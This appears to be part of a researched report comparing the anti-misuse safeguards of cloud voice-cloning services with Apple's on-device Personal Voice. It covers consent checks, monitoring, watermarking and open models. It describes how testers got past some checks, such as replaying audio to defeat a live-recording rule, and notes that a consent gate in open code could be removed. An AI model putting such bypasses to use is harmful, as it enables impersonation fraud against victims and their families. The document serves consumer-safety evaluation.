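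### What Consumer Reports tested

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from March 2025, is the best-known test of cloud services' safeguards. It covers six free or cheap products chosen with differing safeguards: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Resemble AI and Descript. Researchers tried to use each product to clone the voice of one of the organisation's employees from publicly available audio, as a stranger might.

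Voices were easy to clone with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four relied on users to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone, and the other three were free. Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account.

Resemble AI required the user to record audio live instead of uploading a file. The researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer, although IT Brew reports that the clone was not "compelling". A year earlier, Ahmed (2024) had told the Senate on Resemble AI's behalf that the company blocked any clone whose consent clip did not match the voice in the other recordings. That check can catch an impostor who reads the consent line in their own voice, but not replayed recordings if every clip comes from the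 same victim.

Descript had the strongest safeguard of the six. It required the speaker to record a specific consent statement, which a stranger is unlikely to find in existing audio, but the researchers noted that someone could generate the statement with another cloning tool. Consumer Reports says four companies failed to take basic steps, while NBC Miami counts five with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI.

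Consumer Reports did not test Apple, so any comparison with Personal Voice rests on documented design, not a common test. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study also had a small sample and relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and that some companies did not reply.

The results are still relevant to Apple's design, because Personal Voice requires both a live recording, as Resemble AI does, and prescribed words, as Descript does. Replayed audio got past Resemble AI's live-recording rule, so requiring a microphone offers little protection by itself, and much of Apple's protection depends on the prescribed words.

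The Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify Studio, Speechify's product for voice-over work, for a 2026 complaint. As a safeguard, the service displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it accepted a recording of different words that the testers played instead. It is unknown whether Personal Voice would also accept the wrong words.

### What the companies have changed

Several companies defended their practices when Consumer Reports questioned them in November 2024. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a voice captcha (a prompt the speaker must read aloud) and "No-Go Voices", which blocks users from cloning the voices of hundreds of public figures. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America.

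PlayHT no longer exists as a public service. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*, reported that Meta had bought the company, by then called PlayAI, in July 2025. *Best Play.ht Alternative in 2026*, a page by its competitor Notevibes, dates the shutdown to 31 December 2025.

Speechify has made the clearest change to its consent rules. Until September 2026, a developer who used its cloning software could prove consent by sending the speaker's name and email address. Now the speaker must read aloud a phrase the company issues. According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company checks the recording against both the phrase and the voice being cloned, then keeps it as a record. Apple has not described a check this strict.

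In its instructions to developers, Speechify calls cloning without such a check "a safety liability". It gave developers less than its usual 12 months to switch, but left existing clones unchanged, including any made without permission. The change came less than two months after the complaint, though Speechify does not link the two. The complaint concerned the company's consumer products, but the new rule applies to its developer interface. Speechify does not say on its developer pages whether the consumer products have changed too.

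ElevenLabs' requirements are less clear. In its instant cloning guide, the company tells users to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice. ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions technological verification only for professional cloning, but *Voice cloning* says both methods include a voice captcha. According to the same page, the captcha can show only that the requester was present and taking part, not that the uploaded recordings are theirs. Without a new test, it is safer to assume that professional clones require a voice check and instant ones may not.

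OpenAI, which was restricting access to its cloning system when Consumer Reports published its study, now also has a consent step. OpenAI's *Create voice consent* shows developers how to submit a recording of a consent phrase. They can send it as an ordinary audio file, so protection against impostors depends on the phrase itself.

### The designs side by side

The table compares Personal Voice with the two cloud products whose current design is best documented.

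| | Personal Voice | ElevenLabs instant cloning | Speechify Studio, as tested for the July 2026 complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source audio | Prompt phrases read into the device's microphone | Uploaded or newly recorded audio, at least 10 seconds | Uploaded or newly recorded audio, 5 to 60 seconds |
| Proof of consent | Licence terms; no documented check of who is reading | User's confirmation; unclear whether a voice check applies | Checkbox and a typed name |
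| Export | Speech plays aloud or in calls; Apple says apps cannot capture it | Service returns audio; the clone stays in the account | MP3 or WAV files |
| Identity check | Face ID, Touch ID, passcode or password | Screening at sign-up | Email address |
| Monitoring after creation | None documented | Automated and human review, bans | Testers found none |

On proof of consent, Apple's documented design is no stronger than a checkbox. Its advantages are in the limits on source audio and export.

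A passcode prevents other people from accessing a finished voice, but it does not identify the voice's creator to Apple or anyone else. A cloud account can link a clone to a customer if the company knows who the customer is. Consumer Reports recommended that services collect credit card details for this reason. An email address under a false name is much less useful to investigators.

### What an operator can do afterwards

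A cloud company can act after someone has cloned a voice, but Apple cannot do this for speech generated privately on a device. ElevenLabs says it looks for misuse with automated classifiers, human reviewers and internal investigations. It can trace audio to the account that generated it, ban the customer and refer crimes to the police. Anyone whose voice has been cloned can report it under ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026.

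If a fraudster used ElevenLabs to clone someone's voice and call his family, the company could find the account, stop it from generating more speech and look for other victims. If the fraudster used Personal Voice, Apple would have nothing to search, so the family would have to rely on phone records and whatever the police could recover from the device.

But a company that can monitor its customers may choose not to. The Consumer Federation of America asked Speechify to read out scripts from known scams, including one in which a frightened grandchild needs $5,000 for bail. Speechify generated them all without a warning. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone read the New Hampshire message, more than two years after the original calls. According to its privacy policy, Speechify's employees do not monitor user content.

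Monitoring would also be a poor fit for a communication aid. Consumer Reports wants services to detect and block phrases that scammers commonly use. A person with ALS might need those same phrases after a real car accident, and a filter could leave them unable to call for help. Logs kept to help trace fraudsters would also contain most of what this person says to their family and doctors. According to Gradient Flow's summary of the study, some companies reserve the right to train on customers' voice data or share it with others.

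In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its synthetic speech (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). Fletcher, in the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says the watermark survives trimming, compression and changes of speed, and that anyone can check a clip with a free online detector. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, the company started with free users and some paid features, and planned to cover all its audio products during July. Audio generated before June 2026 does not have the watermark.

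Fletcher reports a high detection rate and few false alarms but gives no figures and does not mention phone calls or speech re-recorded from a loudspeaker. Even if the mark survives a call, few people will record the caller and upload the clip while a relative seems to be crying for help. Apple could in principle add a similar mark on the device without learning what the user typed.

### Cloning from old recordings

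Accepting uploads of existing audio makes cloud services easier to abuse, but it also makes them useful to people for whom Personal Voice comes too late. People like the mother who had mostly lost her speech before her ALS diagnosis may still have recordings of their voice in voicemails and family videos. Personal Voice can't use these recordings, but a cloud service that accepts uploads can try to recreate the voice from them.

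The quality of a cloned voice depends on the recordings used to make it. ElevenLabs warns that its instant cloning copies background noise and mouth clicks along with the voice. Software can first isolate one speaker from a recording of several, but this becomes unreliable when people often talk over each other, as in many home videos. Speaking style matters too, since a clone made from calm narration may sound different when used for strongly emotional speech.

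ElevenLabs says its technology helps "bring voices back" for people who have lost their speech to accident or illness, but its safety page gives no results for people with ALS or anyone else. The study of patients awaiting tongue surgery found that voice clones made from brief recordings could closely match the speaker. Those recordings were made in a clinic, though, so the study offers little evidence of how well a clone made from an old voicemail would match.

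Stricter consent checks could shut these people out. A person who cannot speak cannot read Descript's consent statement or Speechify's new phrase aloud. A relative can't read the phrase for them either, because Speechify compares the recording with the voice being cloned. The old checkbox allowed both people who cannot speak and impostors to clone a voice.

Companies could have staff handle cases where a patient has only old recordings. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising voice cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. Staff could ask for medical evidence and confirm consent with the patient through an AAC app or in writing. This would cost more and take longer than a checkbox, but the delay matters less for these patients because they aren't trying to finish a recording session while they can still speak.

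### Models anyone can run

Cloning a voice on the user's own computer does not by itself prevent misuse. The researchers in the tongue-surgery study cloned voices offline on a single machine, which protected their patients' privacy. Working offline gives a fraudster the same privacy, because no company receives the victim's recordings, reads the scripts or can close the account. The software can also save the cloned speech as an ordinary file.

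Openly available models also let users change the safeguards. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, demonstrates a "consent gate" that unlocks the cloning model only after the speaker has recorded their consent. The model learns the voice from that recording, so it clones the person who consented. Hugging Face explains that users can also modify the code to work from other voice files, which it suggests for speakers who agree to the use of their online recordings. But someone who can edit the code can presumably also remove the gate.

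Personal Voice differs from these models because Apple controls the software around it. Apple sets what audio the phone accepts, which apps may use the voice and where the sound can go, and an ordinary user cannot change those rules. This closed system restricts misuse, whereas on-device training keeps the recordings private.

Open models also limit what stricter cloud services can achieve, since a determined fraudster can switch to software that no company operates. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source tools complicate matters, but still thought it worth pressing American companies to do better. The cloud products she studied needed only a web browser and a few clicks. Setting up a model on one's own computer takes more effort and skill, which will deter some would-be impostors.
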